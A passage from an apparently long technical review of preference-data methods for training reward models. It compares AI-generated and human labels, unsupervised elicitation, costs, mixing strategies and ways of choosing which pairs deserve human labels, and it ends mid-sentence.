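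The averages include groups that ICM did not help. Compared with a prompt that only named the group, ICM brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or US political independents, and it lowered accuracy for Brazil. On the country survey, smaller models usually recovered only half to two-thirds of the gain from true labels, and the smallest, OLMo-3-7B, got worse on three of the study's four tasks. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that pretraining text may contain too little about some groups, or misrepresent them. If so, some preferences may be impossible to elicit even when the prompt names the group. They found that in such cases it helped to add human answers to the questions the model was least certain about.

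### Moral judgments

People have written a great deal about right and wrong, so moral judgments should suit a method that relies on pretraining. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to about 2,000 items from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' judgments about everyday behavior. ICM's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time with each of the four models they tried. Models fine-tuned on ICM labels did about as well as those fine-tuned on human labels.

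ICM's accuracy varied by task on ETHICS, a second dataset. With Mistral 7B, ICM raised accuracy from 67% to 96% on whether an action was clearly wrong, but only from 49% to 60% on which of two experiences was more pleasant. One pair compares playing hide-and-seek with a delighted younger brother to playing it until he is tired enough to nap. The pleasantness task is the only one of the four ETHICS tasks that compares two options, as preference labels do, and it had the lowest accuracy with every model.

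Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether the models affirmed human rights equally for 213 groups of people. Pretrained models failed on 12.0% of the statements, chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. ICM may have an advantage on this test because it selects labels that are easy to predict from one another, and labels are easier to predict when every group gets the same answer.

Finally, they trained a reward model for moral judgments. ICM labeled 4,000 of about 199,000 examples. They trained an initial reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest, and then trained a second reward model on the full set. The second model's accuracy was between 71.3% and 75.4%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. A policy trained with the second model won 71.7% of comparisons against a policy trained with the one trained on human labels.

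That win rate is hard to interpret. If the two reward models were about equally accurate, the policies should be about equally good. Alizadeh and colleagues don't report who or what judged the comparisons, and a judge's biases could produce a large difference that has little to do with the human labels.

### When something else stands out more

ICM relies on the assumption that the most coherent way to label the data is also the right one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets where this assumption is doubtful. Instead of ICM, they tested a less compute-intensive method that repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples. They also tested probes, which extract a judgment from the model's internal activations.

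First, they added a misleading feature to pairs of right and wrong math solutions. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the verb tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. The labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

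A reward model could fail in the same way on preference pairs. If agreement with the user stands out more than accuracy, the method may label the more agreeable answer as better throughout the data. Those labels would be very consistent with one another, so a high mutual predictability score would not reveal the problem.

Next, they changed the balance of the training data in a task that involved telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Preference pairs largely avoid this problem because each pair yields one true claim and one false one. Imbalance would matter more for a developer who labels single answers as acceptable or unacceptable.

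Their third test mixed math solutions with political claims that have no objectively right answer. The methods were about as confident about the political claims as about the math. They could likewise give confident labels to preference pairs that annotators disagree on because of taste.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies: combining many probes and adding labeled examples from an easier task. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The researchers warn that failures may go unnoticed, because people are most likely to use these methods where they have no trustworthy labels to check the results.

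Wen et al. anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledge that ICM only elicits concepts that are salient to the model, and that people would still need to check whether the model interprets its instructions as intended. The discussion of the January study by Shrivastava and colleagues covered how much checking is enough. A reader worried that developers would adopt the smallest fix that passes the latest benchmark. The reply was that a method that solved 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, would be worth using where a 90% solution helps.

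### Learning from web text

ICM still relies on the model's judgments of pairs of answers. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, train a reward model without any such judgments. They cut each passage of web text in two and use the first part as a prompt. The second part is the chosen answer, and the second parts of the other passages in the batch are the rejected ones. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. They train with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, plus a penalty that keeps the rewards close to zero.

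Fan and colleagues used 11 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages about math. With Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, rose by up to 7.7 points on average, including 16.1 points on math and 5.4 on safety. These are the highest gains at any point in training, and a developer without labeled test data would not know when to stop training.

When they cut the text only between sentences instead of anywhere, the average gain shrank from 7.7 points to 0.8. They attribute the drop to easier comparisons, because cutting only between sentences tends to fill a batch with passages from unrelated documents. When cuts can fall anywhere, many of the wrong continuations come from the same document, so the model has to follow the argument to reject them.

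The final scores are still low. The Llama model reached 36.2% on RewardBench 2, up from an implied starting score of about 28.5%. The best result, 57.0%, came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. That tuning may have given it information about what people want from an assistant before it saw any of the web text.

The reward models were more useful for choosing between math solutions. Using one to pick from several Llama 3.1 8B answers to grade-school problems improved accuracy by about 5 points more than using an untrained reward model. Without the penalty on large rewards, accuracy peaked at a few candidates and eventually fell below random selection as more were added.

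It makes sense that this signal works for math, where a correct step is often the most natural continuation of the previous ones. It is much less useful for predicting which of two relevant, correct answers someone would prefer. The forum votes that Wang and colleagues used had a similar limit.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) applies a related idea to images. Its reward model learns from deliberately damaged captions and images, with the undamaged version treated as the better one. The largest version of the model matches or beats GPT-4o on three benchmarks without human preference labels. However, the kind of damage determines what the model learns to reward, so the researchers' choice of damage provides some of the guidance that labels would. Benchmark accuracy also stopped improving regardless of how they changed the training, and a higher benchmark rank did not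 predict better choices among a policy's own outputs. The only supervision that improved those choices came from automatic checks of the policy's own outputs.

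## Do models trained on AI labels match models trained on human labels?

When people and a language model label the same pairs of answers, policies trained on the two sets of labels are usually about equally good. When the two kinds of data are compared at equal cost, synthetic data is clearly better on small budgets, but on one task carefully collected human data did better for two of three models once there were thousands of human examples.

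### The same pairs, labeled twice

Lee and colleagues made the original comparison in 2023. They used about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries from OpenAI and two sets of more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. All of these pairs already had human labels, and the researchers labeled them again with PaLM 2 L, a large version of Google's model. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to tune the same starting policy, the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

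Three people rated each set of answers. They ranked summaries and helpful answers from best to worst, but on the harmlessness task they marked each answer as harmless or harmful because many were equally safe. The baseline in this table is the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Result | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels beat baseline | 73% | 61% |
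| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels beat baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers, AI labels | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless answers, human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers, baseline | 64% | 64% |

The win rates are adjusted for length with a regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths. The adjusted win rate is the regression's prediction for equal lengths. The adjustment matters most for summaries, where both tuned policies averaged about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline, and length accounts for more than half of their lead over the baseline.

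On summaries and helpfulness, models trained on AI labels show no statistically significant difference from models trained on human labels, but Lee and colleagues did not run a non-inferiority test. They collected about 2,000 sets of answers across all their experiments. If 500 of these compared the two summarization policies, the 50% win rate would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The AI-label policy would then narrowly pass a non-inferiority test with a 45% win-rate threshold, but it would fail at the length-adjusted win rate of 47%.

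Results also varied between experiments. When Lee and colleagues tested the same labeling prompt in another experiment, the AI-label policy beat the baseline 67% of the time instead of 71%. That 4-point change is twice the difference between the AI-label and human-label policies in the table.

The way the researchers chose the final policies may have made the AI-label and human-label policies more alike. For every policy, a language model compared four candidate versions with the baseline, and the researchers read roughly a dozen examples. An AI judge therefore had some influence on the choice of human-label policies too.

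The two summarization policies often wrote similar summaries. Where they differed, the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a poster who had not mentioned it, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. In a blind comparison of 70 examples, their summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

The policy trained on AI labels was significantly better on harmlessness than the one trained on human labels. However, the raters judged only whether an answer was harmless, so a policy that declined every request would have scored well. The result doesn't show which labels produced the better assistant overall.

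### How accurate do AI labels have to be?

PaLM 2 L's labels often differed from the human labels, and reward models trained on its labels were worse at predicting human choices on held-out pairs than those trained on human labels.

| Task | Labeler's agreement with human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Reward model accuracy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
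| Helpfulness | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

Lee and colleagues note that 78.0% compares well with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in the original summarization study. But they measured the 78.0% only on pairs where the annotator had a strong preference, and people would presumably agree more often on those pairs too.

Agreement also depended on the prompt. Asking PaLM 2 L to explain its reasoning before choosing usually raised agreement. Adding worked examples helped only on harmlessness, and using eight cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Averaging the results of 16 randomly sampled explanations lowered agreement by up to 5 points.

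Smaller labelers agreed with people less often, 73.8% of the time for PaLM 2 S and 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS. But a policy trained on labels from PaLM 2 XS beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large labeler. After the length adjustment, both win rates were 59%.

One reason may be that many of the small model's errors did little harm in training. PaLM 2 XS preferred the same position after the answers were swapped on 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L. If PaLM 2 XS gives whichever answer comes second a probability of 0.8, averaging the two orders gives each answer 0.5, so the label only pushes the two rewards closer together. An average slightly off 0.5 counts as fully right or wrong in the agreement rate but has little effect on the reward model. The reward model trained on these labels predicted human choices 66.4% of the time, more often than the labeler did,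 although it was tested on a different sample of pairs.

Another experiment suggests that small differences in label quality can matter. Lee and colleagues trained two summarization policies with labels from the same model but different prompts. The better prompt raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. Yet a 15-point drop in agreement made little difference in a different experiment. With so few policies, it is hard to tell how much of either result is due to chance. Reward model accuracy was no better a guide in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the better policy came from the less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%).

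The low accuracy of the AI-trained reward models would otherwise imply a small saving. At the 1.1 points per doubling from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the 5.1-point gap on summaries would equal 4.6 doublings:

$$\frac{92{,}000}{2^{5.1/1.1}} \approx 3{,}700$$

The 92,000 AI labels would then be equivalent to about 3,700 human labels. This is a rough estimate, since it applies a slope measured on other models to fewer labels than that study tested.

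Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost $0.06 from GPT-4, including comparing the two responses in both orders and writing an explanation, and $0.67 from a person. At those prices, the AI labels would cost about $5,500 and the 3,700 human labels about $2,500, so it would have been cheaper to reach the same accuracy with human labels. At Lambert's 2026 prices, the AI labels would cost less than $920 and the human labels at least $3,700.

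The tie between the policies suggests that this calculation undervalues AI labels. The accuracy test uses held-out labels from the same annotators who supplied the human training labels. A reward model trained on their labels can learn their habits, which raises its accuracy on the test but may not produce a policy that the final raters prefer.

### Skipping the labels

Lee and colleagues also tried a method that needs no preference labels or reward model. During reinforcement learning, PaLM 2 XS rates each new answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each number:

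$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

They then rescale it to between −1 and 1. Policies trained this way beat the baseline 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpfulness. Raters preferred this method's summaries to those from the policy trained on PaLM 2 XS's preference labels 60% of the time, or 56% after the length adjustment.

A possible explanation is that a reward model learns from answers written by the original policy and becomes less reliable as the policy changes. A model that rates answers directly does not depend on those old examples, but it must run on every answer the policy writes during training. For helpfulness, the rating model was identical to the policy before training, so the policy improved using ratings from its own starting version.

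### Do newer labelers agree with people more often?

Models newer than PaLM 2 have not always matched human labels much more often. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 405B on the same three tasks. When the model compared two answers, it matched the human labels 72.8% of the time on summaries, 68.1% on helpfulness and 60.3% on harmlessness. Scoring each answer separately raised these rates to 79.3%, 74.3% and 81.6%, so the labeling method clearly matters. These results are not directly comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, who used different samples.

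*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) replaced 155,577 human labels from Arena, where users vote between chatbots, with labels from an LLM judge. The judge matched the original votes 68.1% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from users disagreeing with each other.

Agreement was higher on 300 Chinese prompts in *TaP* (2025). Three PhD students agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and the language models agreed with the students between about 80% and 90.3% of the time. The models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Because the models tend to make the same choices, combining their labels might remove fewer errors than combining labels from several people.

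### A newer comparison using the same pairs

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o labels with human labels on 161,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the model's answers from before and after DPO.

The researchers considered many of the human labels wrong, so they trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the Anthropic labels and 20% of the summary labels. They used the corrected labels as the human labels in most of their experiments, but an appendix gives results for the originals.

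| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, Anthropic pairs | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Corrected human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts for each dataset, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Training on the original human labels did no better than training on GPT-4o's labels for summaries, and its 1.8-point lead on the Anthropic pairs could be due to chance. This agrees with the earlier tie, which involved older models and a different training method.

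The Anthropic result is weak evidence for a tie, though. Both policies won about half of their comparisons with the model they started from, so neither set of labels had improved it much. The starting model had also been trained on the answers people preferred in these same pairs, so even the GPT-4o policy relied on human labels.

The corrected labels beat GPT-4o by 6.5 points on the Anthropic pairs. The improvement came from a reward model trained on all the human labels, whose scores could override individual annotators' labels. Human labels may therefore contain more useful information than a policy gets from training on them directly. Xu and colleagues also propose having people label only selected pairs, which is a separate question from whether AI labels can replace human labels throughout.

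The training method can also change which labels appear better. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared policies trained on 50,000 original Anthropic labels with policies trained on labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In one human evaluation, the policy trained with DPO on the probe's labels won 22% of comparisons and lost 61%. With IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of always widening it, people preferred the policy trained on the probe's labels. The probe's labels are not labels from a prompted language model, and the evaluation covered only 250 pairs in total. Still, researchers who use only one training method could mistake that method's sensitivity to noise for a general weakness of the labels.

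### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal budgets rather than equal numbers of labels. They tuned Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each kind of data, first on the preferred answers and then with DPO. For 2,048 test prompts, an LLM judge compared each model's answers with reference answers from existing datasets.

In the synthetic data, models generate the text as well as the labels. An 8-billion-parameter model writes both sides of a conversation, playing a user with a randomly chosen persona, such as a person in a particular job, and ends with two candidate answers from the assistant. For summaries, it writes a Reddit-style post and then two summaries of it. Qwen3-32B compares each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority decides the label.

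A finished synthetic example costs $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization. Nearly all of that pays for the 32 comparisons per pair. Of the $1,068 spent on about 105,000 helpfulness pairs, only $16 went to writing the conversations. With one comparison per pair, the helpfulness dataset would have cost about $48, but the labels would have been noisier.

The human price of $1.30 is less certain. Banerjee and colleagues derived it from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 45,000 conversations in which they tried to provoke harmful answers, a different task from choosing between two summaries. The estimate covers only the workers' pay, and the human datasets in their study came from other projects with their own costs.

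| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic helpfulness examples | Synthetic summarization examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then leveled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget. The share of Olmo's answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

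Banerjee and colleagues attribute the early plateau to the quality of the data, since one model wrote all the answers and one model labeled them. Errors shared by all the labels would cause such a plateau. Training for too long on similar text could also explain the decline.

Models trained on up to $1,000 worth of human preferences from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset barely improved on their untrained versions. With 10,000 human examples, which cost $13,000, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not. Almost as many synthetic examples cost $100, so each human example helped Llama and Qwen more than each synthetic one, although synthetic data was the better buy on a small budget.

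On summarization, models trained on human data never matched those trained on synthetic data. Llama reached 59% with 10,000 human examples and 72% with its best synthetic dataset. Qwen trained on 12,000 human examples, which cost $15,600, still scored lower than Qwen trained on a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic examples, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000. Synthetic summaries therefore seem to have been better training data even at similar dataset sizes, so their lower price explains only part of their advantage.

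### How much more did human data cost?

According to the paper's summary, the human budget needed to close the gap on helpfulness is about a hundred times the synthetic one. The exact multiple depends on which synthetic budget one compares with the cost of 10,000 human examples.

| Synthetic budget | Human cost multiple at $1.30 per example | Human cost multiple at $10 per example |
|---|---|---|
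| $1,000, the largest tested | 13 | 100 |
| $400 | 33 | 250 |
| $200 | 65 | 500 |

The $1,000 budget is a poor comparison because adding synthetic data had stopped helping by then. Banerjee and colleagues say that $200 to $400 was enough for high win rates, which gives a multiple between 33 and 65 at their price for human data. For Llama and Qwen, these multiples are upper limits because the study has no helpfulness results between 769 and 10,000 human examples, and the crossing could lie anywhere in that range. If it came at 5,000 examples, or $6,500, the multiple would be between 16 and 33.

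Banerjee and colleagues repeated their cost analysis with prices for human data between $1.00 and $1.60 and reached the same conclusions. Lambert reports a much wider range, from $1 to $10 or more. A higher price would strengthen the case for synthetic data on small budgets, but two models would still do better with 10,000 human examples than with any amount of synthetic data tested.

### Was the comparison fair to human data?

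The human and synthetic datasets contain different prompts and answers, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the labels. Some of the synthetic data's advantage could come from better-written answers.

The grading may also have favored synthetic data, especially on summaries. The instructions for the labeling model and for the judge, gpt-oss-20b, use coverage, accuracy and coherence as the main criteria. Both sets of instructions give little weight to polished prose and the poster's tone. Training on the synthetic labels therefore taught the models much of the standard that the judge later applied. OpenAI's labelers had made their choices years earlier under different instructions.

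The judge was also instructed to favor concise summaries and to rule against any summary longer than the original post. Models trained on human summaries wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, while those trained on synthetic ones averaged 92. Banerjee and colleagues cite the shorter summaries as a reason to doubt that length explains the synthetic data's success. That makes sense if judges prefer long summaries, but this judge was instructed to prefer short ones.

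The helpfulness test prompts came from Anthropic's dataset, which the synthetic conversations were also patterned on. HelpSteer3 has no such connection to the test, so its overtaking the synthetic data for two models is more impressive.

To check the judge, two of the researchers labeled 50 comparisons for each task.

| Who is compared | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 80% | 60% |
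| Judge and one researcher | 72% | 78% |
| Judge and the other researcher | 76% | 66% |
| Judge and a second LLM judge | 84% | 66% |

The judge agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, but the sample is too small to show much more. An agreement rate of 72% on 50 items has a margin of error of about 12 points. The two researchers agreed on only 60% of summaries, so matching that rate is a weak test of the judge. The check with the second judge used many more comparisons, but the two judges disagreed on about a third of the summaries.

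The study's small scale also limits its results. The researchers tuned three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The plateau might be higher if a stronger model wrote the synthetic answers, and larger models might learn differently from the same human examples.

### Mixing the two kinds of data

Simple ways of combining a few reliable human labels with many cheap AI labels have mostly produced disappointing results. Lee and colleagues added AI-labeled summaries to the full set of human labels and trained one reward model on both. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone. It won 48% of direct comparisons between the two policies, so the extra AI labels brought no measurable benefit.

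Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data. Because synthetic examples are so cheap, even a small share of the money fills most of the dataset. If a share α goes to human data, the ratio of human to synthetic helpfulness examples is about

$$\frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{synthetic}}} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{1}{130}$$

Even when 90% of the budget goes to human annotation, there are 14 synthetic examples for every human one. The researchers therefore tested splits that spend 95% to 99% of the budget on human annotation. At 99%, the helpfulness dataset has about 9,900 human examples and 12,700 synthetic ones.

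Averaged across training runs, mixtures of human and synthetic data almost always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's win rates on summaries were 52% to 56% when trained on the mixtures, compared with 59% when trained on human data alone and 72% on synthetic data alone. For Qwen on helpfulness, one of the two runs slightly beat the best result from human data at two of the splits, but the average of the two runs did not.

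Llama's summaries were worse after training on mixed data than on either source alone. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, but dilution alone would put the result between the two. The model may have learned conflicting styles from the two sources. When trained on mixed summaries, it wrote only 37 tokens on average, far fewer than with human or synthetic data alone.

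Xu and colleagues had slightly better results when they replaced labels without changing the answers. Swapping 6% of GPT-4o's labels on the Anthropic pairs for randomly chosen human labels, after correction, raised the win rate from 49.2% to 52.5%. On summaries, replacing 7% raised the win rate from 59.2% to 59.8%, which is within the margin of error. Here both kinds of label apply to the same pool of answers, so the policy doesn't have to learn two styles of writing.

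Statistical theory also gives some support for combining human and AI labels. Xia and colleagues prove that, with enough data, adding corrected AI labels gives a more accurate estimate of how often people would prefer one policy to another than human labels alone. The proof requires the AI labeler's preference probabilities to approach those of people as the data grows, so it doesn't cover a labeler with a lasting bias. It also requires using the human labels to correct the AI ones, and none of these simple mixtures included that correction.

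### Human datasets differ too

Banerjee and colleagues found large differences between human datasets. Training on HelpSteer3 improved all three models as the budget grew, while training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) left all of them worse than before. Anthropic's dataset fell in between, even though the test prompts came from the same source. The Anthropic result deserves some caution because it conflicts with an appendix, which states that the researchers used that data only for testing and as a template.

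SHP infers preferences from Reddit scores, treating a comment as better than another on the same post if it scored higher despite appearing later. The later comment had less time to collect votes, so its higher score is a reasonable sign that readers liked it more. But they may have liked it because it was funny or fitted the community, rather than because it would have been a helpful answer from an assistant.

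The researchers tried to clean SHP by keeping only four forums with well-structured questions, taking one pair per post, and requiring one comment to have more than twice the other's score. The gap with HelpSteer3 remained for every model. They conclude that the problem lies in the preferences themselves, not the topics.

The comments' style could matter just as much. Before DPO, each model trains on the preferred answers, which for SHP means learning to write like a Reddit user. An assistant that writes this way may lose to the reference answers even if all the preference labels are right. Training on the same comments with AI labels would help separate the two explanations.

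Lee and colleagues also tried SHP and found no meaningful improvement over the baseline after adjusting for length, whether the labels came from people or PaLM 2. This suggests that the Reddit votes are not the only problem with SHP. It also shows that human and AI labels can produce similar results because the policy learns very little from the dataset with either.

The helpfulness comparisons by Lee and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues used Anthropic's labels, which came from crowdworkers given little guidance. Those labels are easier to match than careful ones. HelpSteer3's annotators compared answers from AI assistants and followed explicit guidelines. A stricter test would use a language model to relabel the HelpSteer3 pairs, then train one policy on the human labels and another on the AI labels.

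## Which pairs are worth a human's time?

The mixtures of human and synthetic data in the previous section divided a budget without regard to which pairs most needed a human label. Choosing those pairs can make each human label more useful. However, the largest saving reported for this approach comes from an experiment with no human labelers.

Suppose an AI labeler picks the answer most people prefer with probability *a*, and a single human annotator picks it with probability *h*. Replacing the AI label with a human one changes the chance of a correct label by *h* − *a*. The numbers in this table are invented.

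| Pair | AI labeler right | Annotator right | Change from using a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is plainly rude | 98% | 95% | −3 points |
| Two good answers in different styles | 55% | 60% | +5 points |
| One answer contains a subtle factual error, and the annotator can look it up | 60% | 95% | +35 points |

An AI labeler's uncertainty would be about the same for the difference in style and the factual error, but only the factual error is worth much of a person's time. Uncertainty can therefore rule out easy pairs, but it can't separate pairs that are hard for the AI from pairs that people disagree on.

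### When AI raters see little difference, people disagree

In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), about nine people rated each of two answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Some participants read the answers and others listened to them. GPT-4o rated the answers ten times. The further apart GPT-4o's average ratings of the two answers were, the more the people agreed with one another, with a rank correlation of 0.38 for text and 0.23 for audio. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash showed the same pattern.

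When the AI ratings were furthest apart, a single person's rating favored the same answer as the whole panel on 76% to 78% of prompts. When the AI ratings were closest, it did so on only 49% to 52%, so one person's rating of such a pair predicts the panel's preference about as well as a coin flip.

Broukhim and colleagues suggest collecting two human ratings instead of three when the AI ratings differ by more than 23 points for text or 9 for audio. They estimate this saves about 33% of the cost on the prompts that need only two. If half of all prompts qualified, the total saving would be about 17%.

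Spending more on the ambiguous pairs makes sense for a test set, where every label should be reliable. For training, the same money may be better spent on new pairs where a single label is informative. A developer could also drop the ambiguous pairs, but the model would then learn nothing about tastes on which people differ.

The finding concerns agreement among people, who can agree that the AI raters are wrong. A wide gap between AI ratings is therefore a reason to hire fewer annotators per pair, but not to stop having people check. The study was also small and excluded offensive content and refusals, so it provides little evidence about safety-relevant pairs.

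### Leaving the confident labels to a small model

Confidence can also determine how much a machine-made label counts in training. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small language model on 30% of a dataset's human labels and have it label the other 70%. They then train a larger policy on the machine-labeled pairs, multiplying the loss on each pair by

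$$C = 2\,(p - 0.5)$$

where *p* is the small model's probability for the answer it picked. A label at 55% confidence gets a weight of 0.1, and one at 95% gets a weight of 0.9.

Under the formula for random errors, labels that are wrong with probability *e* multiply the preference signal by 1 − 2*e*. If the small model's confidence is accurate, *e* is 1 − *p* and this factor equals *C*, so weighting by *C* makes each label count in proportion to the signal it carries. Weighting had an average score of 72.3% over six comparisons, compared with 68.5% for keeping only the most confident 30% of labels.

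The policies trained this way scored higher than policies trained with DPO on all the human labels in seven of eight comparisons, by between 1.0 and 12.3 points. The exception was Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data with the smaller pair of models, where the policy trained on all the human labels scored 2.0 points higher.

The method did surprisingly well given that the small models matched held-out human labels only 63% to 69% of the time on Anthropic's data, although Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs. A model trained on tens of thousands of labels can average out some of the annotators' random errors, and the pairs it is most confident about are those where their preferences are easiest to predict. The full-label baseline weights every human label equally, so the comparison doesn't show whether the results came from the machine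 labels or the weighting. Applying the same weights to the human labels would help separate the two effects.

The scoring is another reason for caution. A reward model, not a person, compared each policy's answers with those of a model that had only been fine-tuned on chosen answers. The small model chose the fine-tuning answers for the machine-labeled policy, and people chose them for the baseline. If each policy was compared with its own starting point, a worse starting point would make the improvement look larger.

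Afzali and colleagues also report that using 20% of the human labels scored higher than using all of them, 70.3% to 69.7%. They ran each experiment once, and elsewhere in the paper the full-label baseline on the same dataset scores 71.9% or 72.7%, depending on the models, so a 0.6-point lead is too small to support the claim.

### Sending suspicious AI labels to people

*RLTHF* uses a reward model to find AI labels that are probably wrong. Xu and colleagues tested the method on the Anthropic pairs and Reddit summaries from their comparison of GPT-4o and human labels. It works as follows:

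1. GPT-4o labels every pair according to written criteria.
2. A reward model trains on those labels. The researchers then rank the pairs by how far it scores GPT-4o's preferred answer above the other one.
3. They trust the labels at the top of the ranking. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly disagrees with the label it was trained on, they reverse the label without asking anyone.
4. People label the pairs next to those at the bottom.
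5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look reliable. The researchers leave out many doubtful AI labels in the early rounds and fewer later.
6. They rank the pairs again with the new reward model and repeat the process.

The idea is that the reward model learns the patterns that dominate GPT-4o's labels, so a label that contradicts them is likely to be a mistake. To reduce human labeling further, the researchers run the process on a random quarter of the data. Each round collects new human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. The final reward model then relabels the whole dataset, and the researchers train a policy on it with DPO.

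After humans labeled 6% of the Anthropic pairs (about 9,700), the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they labeled 7% (about 6,500). The resulting policies won 58.1% and 62.3% of comparisons with the model they started from, while policies trained on the full sets of corrected human labels won 55.7% and 60.2%.

Choosing the pairs was only part of the method. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini and removed parts of the method. The table shows the reward model's accuracy after five rounds.

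| Version | Anthropic pairs | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repeating them or leaving out doubtful AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Even well-chosen human labels had almost no effect when AI labels outnumbered them and the mistaken AI labels stayed in the data. This makes the comparison with randomly chosen pairs hard to interpret. Per human label, the full method improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as random selection on the Anthropic pairs and 5.3 times as much on summaries. But the random baseline only mixed its human labels into the AI-labeled data, and the researchers call it a "strawman approach". Randomly chosen labels might do much better if they were repeated and the doubtful AI labels were removed.

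The method can also miss biases in the AI labels. If GPT-4o consistently favors long answers, the reward model learns to favor them too, and the biased labels end up at the top of the ranking. People don't review that region except to check a sample of less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 of the Anthropic pairs. That is enough to notice a labeler that is using the wrong criteria throughout, but it could easily miss a bias that affects one kind of prompt.

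### Were the human labels real?

*RLTHF* took each human label it needed from the corrected labels described in the previous section. The correction had made every label in the training data match the choice of a reward model trained on all the human labels (161,000 for the Anthropic data). That reward model was in effect the simulated annotator, and its labels were never inconsistent.

The 6% figure shows that the method can reproduce a reward model's preferences from a small share of its labels, but not that 9,700 labels from people would be enough. The 89.6% accuracy measures agreement with the corrected labels, and no model could be expected to match individual crowdworkers that often.

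The noise formula gives a rough idea of what real annotators might change. The original human labels differed from the corrected ones on 25% of the Anthropic pairs and 20% of the summaries. If these differences were random errors, then the number of noisy labels needed to replace one clean label would be

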